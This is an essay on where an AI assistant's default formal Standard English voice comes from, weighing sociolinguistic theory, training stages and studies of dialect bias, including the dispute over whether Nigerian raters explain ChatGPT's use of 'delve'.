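# Whose voice the default AI assistant speaks in, and why it sounds authoritative

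## What register and standard language are, and how an assistant acquires a style

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. A user can tell it to write like a pirate or a tax lawyer. Without such an instruction, it writes in its default persona, using standard English that is fairly formal, tidy and confident in tone. Linguists were describing such styles long before chatbots existed, and they start from the fact that people can give the same information in very different ways.

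Suppose someone asks whether a whale can breathe under water. Here are three answers.

- Standard and formal: "A whale does not possess gills and consequently cannot extract oxygen from water. It must return to the surface in order to breathe."
- Standard and casual: "Nope. A whale doesn't have gills, so it can't get oxygen out of the water. It's got to come up for air."
- Non-standard: "Nope. A whale don't have no gills, so it can't get no oxygen out of the water. It's got to come up for air."

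The answers are equally accurate. In each, the whale has no gills, can't use the oxygen in water, and comes up to breathe. The formal and casual answers differ in most of their vocabulary, while the casual and non-standard answers differ by only three small words, but those three words probably do more to change a reader's picture of who is talking.

### Variety, register and the standard

A variety is any form of a language that goes with a group or a place, such as Scottish English or African American English, which many Black Americans speak and which has its own grammar and sounds. *Everyone has an accent* (Markl and Lai, 2023) distinguishes two terms that people often confuse. An accent involves only pronunciation, while a dialect also has its own grammar and vocabulary.

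A register is the kind of language people use in a particular situation, such as news writing, legal drafting or chat between friends. Chaves and Gerosa (2021) apply the idea to chatbots in *Why should we care about register?* and give an example of designers ignoring it. Golem, a chatbot that guides tourists around Prague, took its sentences straight from an online travel magazine. The information may have been fine, but magazine prose suits a reader planning a trip better than a visitor exchanging messages with a guide.

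Trudgill's *Standard English* uses "register" only for the language of a subject, such as medicine or pigeon fancying, and "style" for the scale from formal to informal. The wider sense of register, which includes formality, suits an assistant better because an assistant's vocabulary, layout and level of formality come together. But Trudgill's narrower definition helps show that whether English is standard is separate from whether it is formal. "The old man was bloody knackered after his long trip" is Standard English, even with the swearing, while "Father were very tired after his lengthy journey" is rather formal but non-standard. Technical talk doesn't require the standard language either. Trudgill describes philosophy professors in Berne discussing Kant in the local Swiss German dialect, with all the proper terminology.

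On this account, standard English is a dialect that differs from the others in a fairly short list of grammatical forms. It has no double negatives, and in the present tense it puts an *-s* on the verb only after *he*, *she* or *it*. Trudgill estimates that 12 to 15 per cent of people in Britain speak it natively, most of them near the top of the social scale. Standard American English is the variety taught in US schools and used in US news and business. Yule notes in *Language and variation* that such standards are easier to describe in their written form than in their spoken form.

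Stubbs (1986) drew the boundary less sharply and placed Standard English where dialect and function overlap, pointing out that success in school examinations depends heavily on mastering its written form. Both positions can hold, because language can in principle be standard without being formal, or formal without being standard, even though most published prose is both. This overlap makes readers' reactions to assistants harder to interpret, since a reader impressed by a standard, formal answer could be responding to either quality.

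Researchers disagree more sharply over whether anybody speaks the standard at all. The linguist Rosina Lippi-Green, in *The standard language myth*, a chapter of the 1997 book *English with an Accent*, treats spoken standard English as an abstraction that people can describe just as they can draw a unicorn. Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2026), in *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language*, likewise hold that no real community speaks it. Much of the apparent conflict with Trudgill's figure of 12 to 15 per cent comes from pronunciation. Trudgill leaves it out of the definition, while Lippi-Green is writing about speech, where uniformity is unattainable. Print comes close to being uniform, and assistants communicate mostly in print.

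A form's merits have little to do with whether it becomes the standard. Milroy (2007), in *The Ideology of the Standard Language*, compares standardization to making every electrical plug the same. English has both *you were* and *you was*, and the standard accepts only the first, though nothing in the language itself dictates that choice. Samuel Johnson's dictionary accepted both *soap* and *sope*. Milroy grants that uniformity is useful, since a standard variety can be understood over a much wider area than a local one. Standard language ideology is the further belief that the chosen form is correct by nature and the others are departures from it. People who hold this belief seldom recognise it as one, because it seems common sense to them that *I seen it* is wrong.

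Prestige is the standing a society gives to a way of speaking that it associates with education, rank or expertise. Milroy argues that it attaches first to speakers, and that people who admire a group come to admire its grammar. Stigma spreads the same way. On this view, "don't have no gills" is as clear as "doesn't have gills" but is stigmatized because of the people who say it. The highest social class does not necessarily set the standard. Milroy observes that the upper classes of Boston and New York had no effect on what became the American broadcasting accent. People who communicate widely for a living, such as journalists, lawyers and business people, seem to have the most influence.

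### Accents, and how language points to people

People often say that some speakers have an accent and others don't. In *The social life of cultural value*, Agha (2003) explains that listeners treat one pattern of sounds, often their own group's, as a baseline and notice an accent only in speech that differs from it. Agha borrows an example from the phonetician John Wells, in which listeners describe the same working-class speaker from Liverpool in different ways, all of them correct. A Chicagoan hears someone British, a Glaswegian someone English, a southern English listener a northerner, other northerners someone from Liverpool, and people in Liverpool someone working-class.

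People can also treat somebody else's speech as the baseline. By some estimates, no more than 3 per cent of Britons fully command Received Pronunciation, the accent long familiar from British broadcasting, yet nearly everyone in Britain recognises it. People value it because it hides where a speaker comes from, though it still reveals their class and schooling.

Americans also consider some regions' English more correct than others'. Lippi-Green reports a study in which the linguist Dennis Preston asked 76 young white people from southern Indiana to rank the fifty states, New York City and Washington DC by how correct their English was. They put their own region among the best and Mississippi last. A speaker from Mississippi may have the same education as one from Ohio, but only the Mississippian gets described as having an accent. Lippi-Green quotes the legal scholar Mari Matsuda, who argues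 that the dominant group's power makes its speech the norm and any other speech an accent. Specialists also treat some speech as having no accent. Markl and Lai reviewed papers from Interspeech, a speech technology conference, and found 15 in which listeners rated how accented second-language speakers sounded. Most of the scales began at "no accent", although everyone has an accent.

Writing, like speech, has baselines that depend on the reader. An American sees *color* as the normal spelling, while a British reader sees it as the American one.

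Linguists use the term indexicality for the way a feature of language comes to point to a kind of person. *Three Waves of Variation Study* (Eckert, 2012) describes how the link forms. People begin to notice a group and some feature of its speech, and the feature can then signal membership of the group by itself. Speakers can then use it to evoke qualities that people associate with the group, and with enough repetition those qualities become part of what the feature conveys. On Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, an old vowel had simply marked a speaker as local. When tourism controlled from the mainland threatened the fishing community's hold on the island economy, some islanders, led by the fishing families, strengthened the vowel, and it came to suggest a particular, authentic kind of islander.

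The same process can raise the status of a whole way of speaking. Agha finds no widely recognised standard of English pronunciation in the seventeenth century. By the end of the nineteenth, people widely regarded Received Pronunciation as a requirement for the upper levels of government and military service. In between, much public discussion of good and bad speech taught people what the accent was supposed to mean.

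These meanings also depend on who the listener thinks is speaking. Eckert cites an experiment by Kathryn Campbell-Kibler on "walking" and "walkin'". Listeners linked the full "-ing" with education, intelligence and formality. But they judged it pretentious when they believed the speaker came from the American South, and they heard "walkin'" as an attempt to be folksy when they believed the speaker was a northerner. It is hard to establish who listeners think is speaking when the speaker is a program.

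### How an assistant comes by its style

An assistant starts out as a base model, a language model trained only to predict how a text continues, whether the text is a news article or a forum thread. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares a base model to an author who can write many characters, because predicting what people write requires some model of the people. With a suitable opening, a base model should be able to produce any of the three whale answers. Developers can even get a rough assistant from a base model without further training, by giving it text laid out as a dialogue. One early set-up put fourteen sample conversations before the user's question and had the model continue the text.

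The choice of training text is the first point at which style can enter. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) lists this choice, along with design protocols, evaluation tests and user feedback, as a place where a preference for standard English can enter.

*Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes the next stage as training on instructions paired with example answers that show what a good response looks like. This makes the model more likely to produce similar answers. If the examples all explain whales formally, the model also learns to be formal, whether or not anyone intended it.

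Preference training works from comparisons. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) outlines the basic procedure: a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Companies pay raters to make such choices in bulk, and sometimes other models stand in for the raters. Developers then train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, to agree with the choices. In the usual formulation, if *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

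P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent. A learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimization, a common alternative, adjusts the language model using the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model.

The formula does not separate accuracy from style. When a rater picks the formal whale answer over the equally true non-standard one, the reward model is trained only on that choice. Ugwuanyi writes that companies typically tell raters to put correctness, accuracy and consistency first. Raters can easily take "correctness" to cover grammar as well as facts. According to *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), developers also curate the examples and the preference data for polish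 and structure.

A company can shape the assistant's manner more directly by writing down what it wants. It can put instructions that the user doesn't see before every conversation, or it can train the model on documents about the assistant. These documents don't need to include examples of the behavior. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of Pangolin doing so. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German.

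A spoken assistant also needs a synthetic voice, so somebody has to choose an accent, a pitch and a pace. Even when the wording is exactly what a text assistant would produce, the voice gives listeners hints of region, class and age. The company cannot avoid this by choosing a voice with no accent, because every voice has one.

Researchers have begun to test which training stage does the most to standardise an assistant's replies. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), for example, compares models before and after preference training. Because the stages involve different people, there are three serious answers to whose voice the default assistant speaks in. Smith and colleagues connect the voice with educated speakers of Standard American English, whose English already has prestige. Alex Hern, a journalist at *The Guardian* whom Ugwuanyi quotes, traced it in 2024 to the workers who train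 the systems, and in particular to the business English of Nigeria. Marks and colleagues attribute it to the Assistant, a character that the base model can already play and that the company refines. A related view emphasises the kind of writing such a character produces.

The other question is whether the style makes an answer more believable than its accuracy warrants, whoever the voice belongs to. Linguists have long studied this question about human speakers with the matched-guise test, in which people judge the same content in different accents, varieties or styles, as a reader might judge the three answers about the whale.

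## The view that assistants speak for educated speakers of standard English

People who hold this view worry that a program with hundreds of millions of users spreads standard language ideology by answering all of them in the same variety of English. In practice that variety is Standard American English, whose norms Smith and colleagues associate with middle-class white men, who have held a disproportionate share of social and political power in the United States. On this view, the assistant speaks for educated speakers of the standard roughly as a strict school does, by treating their English as the English everybody ought to write.

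### How a default can rank people

Smith and colleagues start from four processes that sociolinguists had already described among people. In legitimation, schools and other institutions accept one variety of a language as correct. In stereotyping, listeners take another variety as a sign that its speakers are uneducated or morally suspect. In appropriation, outsiders borrow a group's expressions and profit from them without giving anything back. In erasure, institutions ignore or push out ways of speaking that don't fit.

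They then match these processes to five problems with assistants. An assistant defaults to standard English, and it serves speakers of other varieties less well. When a user asks for another variety, the result is often a caricature, and even a good imitation can be appropriation. Their example is the "Gen Z Translator", a ChatGPT add-on that promises youth slang but frequently produces African American English, with no sign of where the expressions came from. The fifth problem is that an assistant that writes only standard English shuts out other varieties.

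Avoiding one of the last two problems risks causing the other. An assistant that writes African American English risks mockery or theft, and one that won't write it denies its speakers something that speakers of standard English get automatically. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) cites research in which African American users found AI writing tools alienating both when the tools failed to recognize their English and when they tried to imitate it. Smith and colleagues conclude that no single behavior is correct, but they object that a few companies, answerable to shareholders, make the choice for everyone.

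Poor service pressures people who use other varieties of English to switch to the standard. Someone who writes to an assistant in African American English may get a worse answer, or no answer because a filter has mistaken the message for abuse. After a few such exchanges, the person may notice that standard English works better and start using it. Smith and colleagues call this digital code switching, after the habit of changing varieties depending on who is listening. Each switch makes standard English a little more normal as the language for dealing with machines. People also tend to trust automated systems too much, so some may come to take the assistant's English as a model of correct writing.

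Smith and colleagues infer the switching and don't report a study of users doing it, but there is good recent evidence for the poor service. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave models matched reasoning problems in Standard American English and African American English. Every family of models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did worse in African American English. In nine smaller models, the change of variety lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Randomly corrupting the standard version, even by dropping 15 per cent of its letters, lowered accuracy by no more than 1.2 points.

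In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) found a similar penalty for second-language English. They had a model translate real Chinese requests into English at different levels of skill, then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They scored the prompts from one to four on qualities such as vocabulary and organisation. Each extra point on one quality raised the answer's score by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. These effects are small, but they could add up, because a writer who struggles with one quality probably struggles with several.

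Ugwuanyi traces AI systems' preference for British and American English first to their training text. Common Crawl (a huge archive of web pages) and Wikipedia both contain a disproportionate amount of formal English from countries where most people speak the language natively. Smith and colleagues add that the blocklists developers use to clean web text remove non-standard English more often than standard English. Benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare models, can reinforce the bias. Ugwuanyi cites research showing that two well-known benchmarks, GLUE and SuperGLUE, covered a very specific subset of American English, so a model could score well on them without being able to handle any other kind of English.

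Ugwuanyi cites a study of data workers in India, Kenya, Nepal, the Philippines, Nigeria and the United States, who felt constrained by strict quality rules based on Western norms. The rules tended to remove the workers' own ways of writing. Ugwuanyi also draws on Farhang Erfani's argument that raters who apply such rules absorb the rules' idea of good English, even when it counts against the English they speak themselves.

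These links aren't equally strong. GLUE and SuperGLUE belong to an earlier generation of models, and developers no longer use them to guide their work. The evidence about training text is much stronger. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British spellings and words and searched for them in six collections of training text and 21 public datasets for the later stages of training. American forms predominated in all of them. In the later-stage datasets, 76 per cent of nearly 29 million matches were American, and in one category, data on which answers raters consider safer, the figure was 87 per cent. These counts are good evidence that the default is American, but because they only compare standard American with standard British English, they don't show whether it is educated.

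### What comes back when other Englishes go in

The best-known experiment on this used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 reply to about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English. For each variety, they had picked ten distinctive features, such as a local word or a grammatical construction. Two reviewers counted these features in the messages and the replies, and the team averaged their counts.

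| Variety of the message | Share of features kept | Features in messages | Features in replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 78% | 295 | 230 |
| Standard British | 72% | 291 | 210 |
| Indian | 16% | 73 | 12 |
| Nigerian | 13% | 44 | 5.5 |
| Kenyan | 10% | 90 | 9 |
| Irish | 4% | 26 | 1 |
| African American | 3% | 63 | 2 |
| Scottish | 3% | 37 | 1 |
| Singaporean | 3% | 40 | 1 |
| Jamaican | 2% | 51 | 1 |

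The British figure overstates how much the model adapts to British readers. Of the nine British features that survived, eight are also grammatical in American English, including the *-s* in "that helps", so a reply in ordinary American English would score well without adapting to the reader. Spelling is a clearer measure. Distinctively British spelling appeared in 45 per cent of the British messages but about 5 per cent of the replies, while American spelling rose from 4 per cent to 33 per cent. British spelling appeared in 59 per cent of the Indian messages and about 9 per cent of the replies.

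Among the eight non-standard varieties, those with more potential speakers kept more of their features, so the supply of training text probably matters. Smith and colleagues blame institutions for the scarcity of text, because they decided which languages and varieties were worth digitising.

Still, a reply that doesn't copy the user's variety isn't obviously a bad one. A Londoner who gets a letter from Kingston doesn't write back in Jamaican English. The second half of the study is more troubling. Native speakers of each variety judged the replies in 879 exchanges. When GPT-3.5 simply answered, they rated its replies to the eight non-standard varieties 25 per cent more demeaning, 19 per cent more stereotyping and 15 per cent more condescending than its replies to standard messages. Some of the gap may come from differences between the raters, since each variety had its own, or between the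 messages, which ranged from letters to Reddit posts and texts.

Asking the model to reply in the user's own variety of English didn't solve the problem. Raters found GPT-3.5's imitations 9 per cent more stereotyping than its plain replies. GPT-4's imitations were warmer than GPT-3.5's and showed better understanding of the message, but they were also 18 per cent more stereotyping. One Singaporean found the "super exaggerated Singlish" in a reply "slightly cringeworthy".

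Ugwuanyi reports a similar result from Maria Kuteeva, who asked ChatGPT-4 to rewrite an academic abstract in Nigerian English. A Nigerian academic would presumably write an abstract in formal English with a few local turns of phrase. The model exaggerated the words and grammar people associate with Nigeria and drew heavily on Nigerian Pidgin, which is a different language. This is a single attempt, but it bears directly on the view because the request was for educated English from outside Britain and America, and the model didn't produce it.

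Even after a user has asked ChatGPT to stay with British English, it often goes back to American English, according to Christian Mair, whom Ugwuanyi also quotes. Nayeem and Rafiei measured this by asking ten models to answer questions first in English and then in British English. A program classed each 50-word answer as American or British. On encyclopedic questions, 79 per cent of GPT-4o's answers were American by default, and 45 per cent were still American when the request was for British English. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the figures were 76 and 42 per cent. For StableLM, a small model from a British developer, the share fell only from 74 to 70 per cent.

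In a trial on news articles, the program labelled roughly a tenth of the British ones American, and short answers with few regional words must be harder to sort than news. But errors on that scale wouldn't produce figures above 40 per cent.

Nobody seems to have repeated the ten-variety experiment on the models of 2026. The closest test, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), is narrower. It found that all six open-weight models favoured Standard American English even when the user was writing African American English. Grammar triggered this preference most strongly. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, in its review of recent work, lists double negatives, such as the whale's "don't have no gills", among the strongest triggers.

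### Rewriting other people's English

People also ask assistants to tidy up their writing, and the result then carries the assistant's preferences under the user's name. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, 2026) used 1,490 emails, posts and news texts, about two thirds of them in Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English and the rest in American English for comparison. Five small open-weight models rewrote all the texts, and the researchers tracked 108 expressions and constructions typical of the three non-American varieties. In their example, "Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest", which is common in Indian professional English, becomes "Please complete the task & respond promptly."

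When asked to make a text more professional and grammatically correct, the models removed 53 per cent of the tracked expressions. The loss was highest for politeness formulas, at 72 per cent, and lowest for vocabulary, at 37 per cent. The paper's headline average is only 10 per cent, apparently because it includes many texts that had no such expressions. Asking the models to preserve the writer's cultural voice cut the average loss by 29 per cent.

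Anyone who asks for "more professional" prose is asking for some of these changes. But the models also turned "Respected sir" into "Hello", which is less formal, so a preference for formality alone doesn't explain that change. Navneet and colleagues think the models favour Western norms of directness, and this example seems to support that view.

Research abstracts shift in the same direction when AI models rewrite them. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) used software that predicts an author's native language or national variety from an abstract. After AI models rewrote the abstracts, the software correctly identified as few as 11 per cent of the British ones from one period, and it appeared to class texts from other groups as American.

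*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) is the largest study in this area, though it covers style in general rather than dialect. It draws on more than 880,000 texts and tracks Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts from 2018 onwards. The complexity of the writing varied less after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The amount of AI-written text also predicted the later drop in variation for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news.

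They then had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish 2,000 texts from before ChatGPT. The meaning hardly changed, but the variance in complexity generally fell, with significant reductions of 21 to 50 per cent. In at least one case, when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose.

A narrower range of styles doesn't show whose style people are converging on. To study that, Sourati and colleagues used classifiers, programs that predict an author's traits from a text. After the texts were rewritten, the classifiers more often predicted that an author was older, male and a Democrat. This is only weak support for the view, because the age classifier scored 0.35 on the original texts, where random guessing would score 0.24, and the material for sex and party seems to have been only 710 speeches from Congress.

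### Writing like someone and speaking for them

Taken at face value, this evidence shows that assistants write like educated users of standard English, with a strong American slant, but it doesn't establish that they speak for those people. Nigerian judges and Indian civil servants also write standard English, and so do people who want to end its privileges. Ugwuanyi, who has posts in Nigeria and London, criticises standard language ideology in standard academic prose. Smith and colleagues do the same, and state that they used Gemini to help with their paper's grammar and fluency. A text's variety of English may hint at how its author was schooled, but readers can infer little from it about whose interests the text serves, since an assistant could argue for abolishing income tax or for doubling it in the same standard English.

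Some of the evidence concerns how models treat other people's English, which may be unrelated to the English they write themselves. Yang and Zhou and colleagues tested how well models handle the user's English, and other research tests for prejudice. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), nine out of ten models linked African American English with negative adjectives when the speaker was an imagined neighbour, and all ten did so when the speaker was a roommate. A model could have these prejudices whatever kind of English it writes, and a model without them could still answer everyone in Standard American English.

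Zhou and colleagues found that the models' writing shifted with the user's, which one wouldn't expect if the models had a fixed educated voice. The models didn't copy misspellings, but when a prompt had weaker vocabulary and organisation, so did the answer.

People who hold this view would reply that so many people write standard English because schools and employers demand it. Smith and colleagues cite research on Black students in the United States who felt compelled to adopt it, which affected their self-image and their results. On this reasoning, a judge in Lagos learned standard English because a career depended on it, while a child of educated white parents in Ohio picked up most of it at home. Academics who use Gemini to check a paper's fluency are under the same pressure. Holders of the view would also say that the evidence about users' English is relevant, because if people get better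 answers by writing in the assistant's variety, more of them will write in it and the voice will spread.

Defenders of a standard default can argue that a shared variety reaches many people and makes schooling and administration easier. Smith and colleagues accept that standardisation can bring such benefits but say these have never been evenly spread. They also point out that software, unlike a national curriculum, could in theory adapt to each user.

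Their reply is convincing about who benefits. People who grew up close to the standard need very little effort to deal with the default, and everyone else needs a good deal more. The reply is less convincing about whose voice this is, and Smith and colleagues come close to conceding the point. They hold that no real community speaks the standard and note that AI systems don't have social identities in the way people do. They leave open whether a model ought to reflect the position of its makers or aim for a "view from nowhere". If no community speaks the standard, it is hard to see how an assistant that writes it could have any particular group's voice, even if the group benefits.

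Ugwuanyi also allows for influence in the other direction, which Mair calls the "standardisation paradox". The systems that spread standard English have learned from Reddit threads and YouTube transcripts in many kinds of English. They have also learned from raters in Africa and Asia, whose writing habits must leave some trace in the data, although Ugwuanyi doubts it is significant yet.

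## The view that the voice comes from the workers who rate answers

Alex Hern argued in a *Guardian* article of April 2024 that the workers' English had noticeably influenced ChatGPT's, using the word "delve" as his evidence. In the article's central passage, which Ugwuanyi quotes, Hern wrote that ChatGPT uses the word more than the internet at large does, and that Nigerians use it much more in business English than people in England or the United States do. He wrote that the workers training the system supplied examples in the same kind of English, and the result was "an AI system that writes slightly like an African".

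The programmer Simon Willison, in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, called this "a pretty solid theory" and said AI companies send such work to countries like Nigeria because people there have excellent English and wages are low.

Hern and Willison describe different kinds of work, though. Hern's workers write example answers, so their own habits enter the training data directly. Willison's workers compare answers and vote for the best, which adds only their preferences, and people often prefer English they wouldn't write themselves. A rater in Lagos might write one kind of English and choose another, especially if the job's quality rules favour the second kind.

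Hern's theory explains why the assistant overuses words like "delve", which the previous view does not. Educated Americans rarely say "delve", so an assistant that had simply picked up their English wouldn't either. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) identifies 21 words that became much more common in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason, and that ChatGPT used more than scientists did when it wrote abstracts. "Delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words in the published abstracts. ChatGPT also used the 21 words far more often than older abstracts, news texts or Wikipedia did. If its training text resembled those sources, something later in training must have added the excess, and the raters are an obvious candidate.

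### The dispute over "delve"

People had been arguing about "delve" for more than a week when Hern's article appeared. Paul Graham, an American investor and essayist, had posted on X about a stranger's email proposing a project, which he took to be written by ChatGPT because it contained the word. The post drew more than 17 million views. According to the Nigerian news site TheCable (2024), Graham added that people use certain words only when they are writing and "want to sound clever".

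Many of the angriest replies came from Nigerians. Some said they had learned such words at school and used them in formal writing long before ChatGPT. The actor Jemima Osunde listed "gallivant", "perambulate" and "lackadaisical" among the words that secondary school pupils heard from their principals every week. Others warned that Graham's rule would harm African students abroad, whose teachers already suspected them of cheating. The novelist Elnathan John called the post "dangerous and colonial" and recalled that schools had flogged pupils for speaking their own languages. Another user explained that people who grow up where English isn't spoken tend to use "written-first" words because they learned the language by reading.

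These replies are good evidence against Graham's rule. If plenty of people write "delve" unaided, the word is a poor test for ChatGPT, especially when applied to the people who replied. The replies are much weaker evidence for Hern's theory. Knowing that a Nigerian learned the word at school doesn't explain how ChatGPT came to use it so much.

Hern called the outcome "the final indignity". Ugwuanyi objects that this makes sounding African undesirable. Hern may have meant, more kindly, that the workers' own prose now looks fake, since he writes in the next sentence that if AI writing sounds like African English, then African English sounds like AI writing. A LinkedIn post by Rohit Aggarwal, an AI researcher at the University of Utah, is harder to defend. He wondered whether Nigerian raters were also behind ChatGPT's overly polite emails, and asked readers whether they had toned down its "flowery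 outputs".

Ugwuanyi then checked Hern's premise in NOW, a searchable collection of online news from many countries. Between 2018 and 2022, "delve into" appeared 1.47 to 1.69 times per million words. The rate jumped to 4.68 in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year, and was 4.38 in 2024. The highest rates were in several Asian Englishes, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, not in Nigerian or Ghanaian English.

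Ugwuanyi's conclusion that the evidence doesn't support Hern is fair, but the evidence doesn't refute Hern either. NOW contains journalism, and Hern was writing about business English. Office emails and company reports could easily look different. Hern also compared Nigeria only with England and the United States. Nigeria could rank below Malaysia and still be well ahead of those two countries, and Ugwuanyi gives the ranking without each country's rate.

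Results from smaller collections conflict. Juzek and Ward searched the International Corpus of English for their 21 words and found no variety in which they were especially common. But the corpus has about a million words for most varieties, and at the rates Ugwuanyi found in the news before ChatGPT, a million words would contain only one or two examples of "delve into".

Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, found that "delve" was about four times as common in the written Nigerian part of that corpus as in a sample of American English. Chooi counted pairs of neighbouring words, and the Nigerian figure comes from five pairs containing "delve" in 400,000 words. One use of a word can produce two pairs, so the five pairs could represent as few as three uses.

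### A test on two Llama models

Chooi also looked for the raters' influence directly. People in Nigeria did this kind of work on Remotasks, a platform run by the training-data supplier Scale AI, until they lost access in March 2024. Meta released Llama 2 before that, in the summer of 2023, and Llama 3.1 afterward, in July 2024. If Nigerian raters shape a model's style, Llama 2 should show more of their influence than Llama 3.1.

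Chooi gave the same prompts to an assistant from each family and to the base model behind it, then compared the word pairs in their responses with those in the Nigerian and American samples. Chooi's scale runs from 0, when two texts use the same pairs equally often, to 1, when they have no pairs in common.

| Model | Distance from Nigerian sample | Distance from American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 |
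| Llama 2, assistant | 0.6946 | 0.7128 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 |
| Llama 3.1, assistant | 0.7091 | 0.7224 |

Both base models were closer to the Nigerian sample than to the other, by 0.0149. Training as an assistant widened that gap to 0.0182 for Llama 2 and narrowed it to 0.0133 for Llama 3.1. Hern's theory predicts this pattern, but the changes are tiny. Chooi describes Llama 2 as moving towards Nigerian English, but the table shows that both assistants moved away from both kinds of English, and that Llama 2 moved less far from the Nigerian kind than from the other.

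The Llama 2 assistant also preferred "it is" to "it's", while Llama 3.1 preferred "it's". Chooi connects Llama 2's preference for formality with Nigerian schooling, where formal English is a mark of learning. Meta could equally have wanted a chattier assistant by 2024, or trained it on different example answers, and Chooi accepts that such differences might explain the result. The Nigerian and American samples may also contain different kinds of writing. Meta's use of Scale AI's workers is an inference, though a reasonable one, since Meta later bought 49 per cent of the company.

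The Llama 3.1 assistant, which came after the shutdown, produced 12 word pairs containing "delve", and the Llama 2 assistant produced 7 in roughly the same amount of text. If anything, the later model used the word more, but Chooi rightly considers the numbers too small to support a conclusion.

### Exam English

The Kenyan writer Marcus Olang' (2025) explains why his prose resembles ChatGPT's without attributing the resemblance to raters. A client had returned one of his proposals and asked for "a more human touch" because it sounded a little like ChatGPT. Olang' admits the likeness, including the balanced sentences and frequent linking phrases, but argues that ChatGPT writes like the millions of people who went through schools like Kenya's, rather than the reverse.

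Those schools prepared children for the Kenya Certificate of Primary Education. Its English composition paper lasted forty minutes, and the mark, out of 40, could decide whether a child got into a good secondary school. Pupils learned to open with a proverb and return to it at the end. They filled exercise books with impressive synonyms and wrote "strode purposefully" instead of "walked". Teachers read the best essays aloud as models. Olang' traces the style to the English of colonial administrators and missionaries, which kept its prestige after independence because it was associated with university places and office jobs.

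Language models such as ChatGPT train on huge amounts of formal prose, including books, academic papers, encyclopaedias and legal documents. Kenyan exam English descends from much the same kind of writing, so the two are alike without either having copied the other. ChatGPT would still write like a top Kenyan exam pupil even if no Kenyan had ever rated an answer.

Two other writers make similar arguments about Nigeria. In *Delving Into Reader's Digest*, Kọ́lá Túbọ̀sún remembers growing up in Ibadan among old copies of the magazine, which had a regular vocabulary quiz. Túbọ̀sún conjectures that the magazine helped give Nigerians "delve" for "dive" and "panacea" for "solution", and adds that language models also train on magazines, novels and textbooks. The essayist Sam Kriss, in a passage that ayjay (2025) posted in *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?*, argues that because Nigeria has one of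 the world's largest English-speaking populations, a model trained on essentially the whole internet picks up Nigerian habits along with everyone else's.

Kriss's version fits badly with Juzek and Ward's finding that ChatGPT used the 21 words far more often than they appear in the kinds of text it was probably trained on. Olang' has a better answer, because exam English is a whole manner of writing and doesn't depend on any particular word. But a base model was also trained on forum threads and text messages, and can imitate those. Olang' explains where the formal manner could have come from, but not why the assistant uses it by default.

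Olang' describes Kenyan schools that taught British English, "the Queen's English", while Nayeem and Rafiei found that assistants write American English by default. The resemblance between ChatGPT's writing and a Kenyan composition is in organisation and choice of words, which belong to register more than to any national variety.

### Who the raters were, and what OpenAI told them

AI companies publish little about their raters. The fullest description is several years old and concerns InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), OpenAI hired a team of 40 contractors through Scale AI and Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a voluntary survey of the team, which 19 people answered. Filipinos and Bangladeshis made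 up 22 per cent each and Americans 17 per cent. The only African nationality was Zimbabwean, at 5 per cent, which must mean one person. Nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

OpenAI's earlier work on summaries used a more American team of raters. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that 45 per cent of the raters surveyed were American and 30 per cent Filipino.

These surveys don't support the idea that Nigerians dominated the work. They don't rule out Nigerian raters either, because about half the InstructGPT team didn't reply and OpenAI went on training ChatGPT afterwards. Hern's argument would also fit the surveys poorly if it were applied to Asia, where "delve into" is most common in the news. Ugwuanyi's examples are Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, but only one of the raters who replied was Indian, and none came from Malaysia or Hong Kong.

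According to the InstructGPT figures, the raters wrote about 14,400 example answers, most of them very short. The raters had made up the great majority of the prompts themselves, and half the answers to those prompts ran to 18 tokens (words or parts of words) or fewer. That is about one sentence, too short to show much of anyone's business English. The raters made far more judgments, ranking four to nine answers from best to worst for each of some 33,000 prompts, which gave the reward model 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. Most of their influence probably came through choosing answers (Willison's route) rather than writing them (Hern's).

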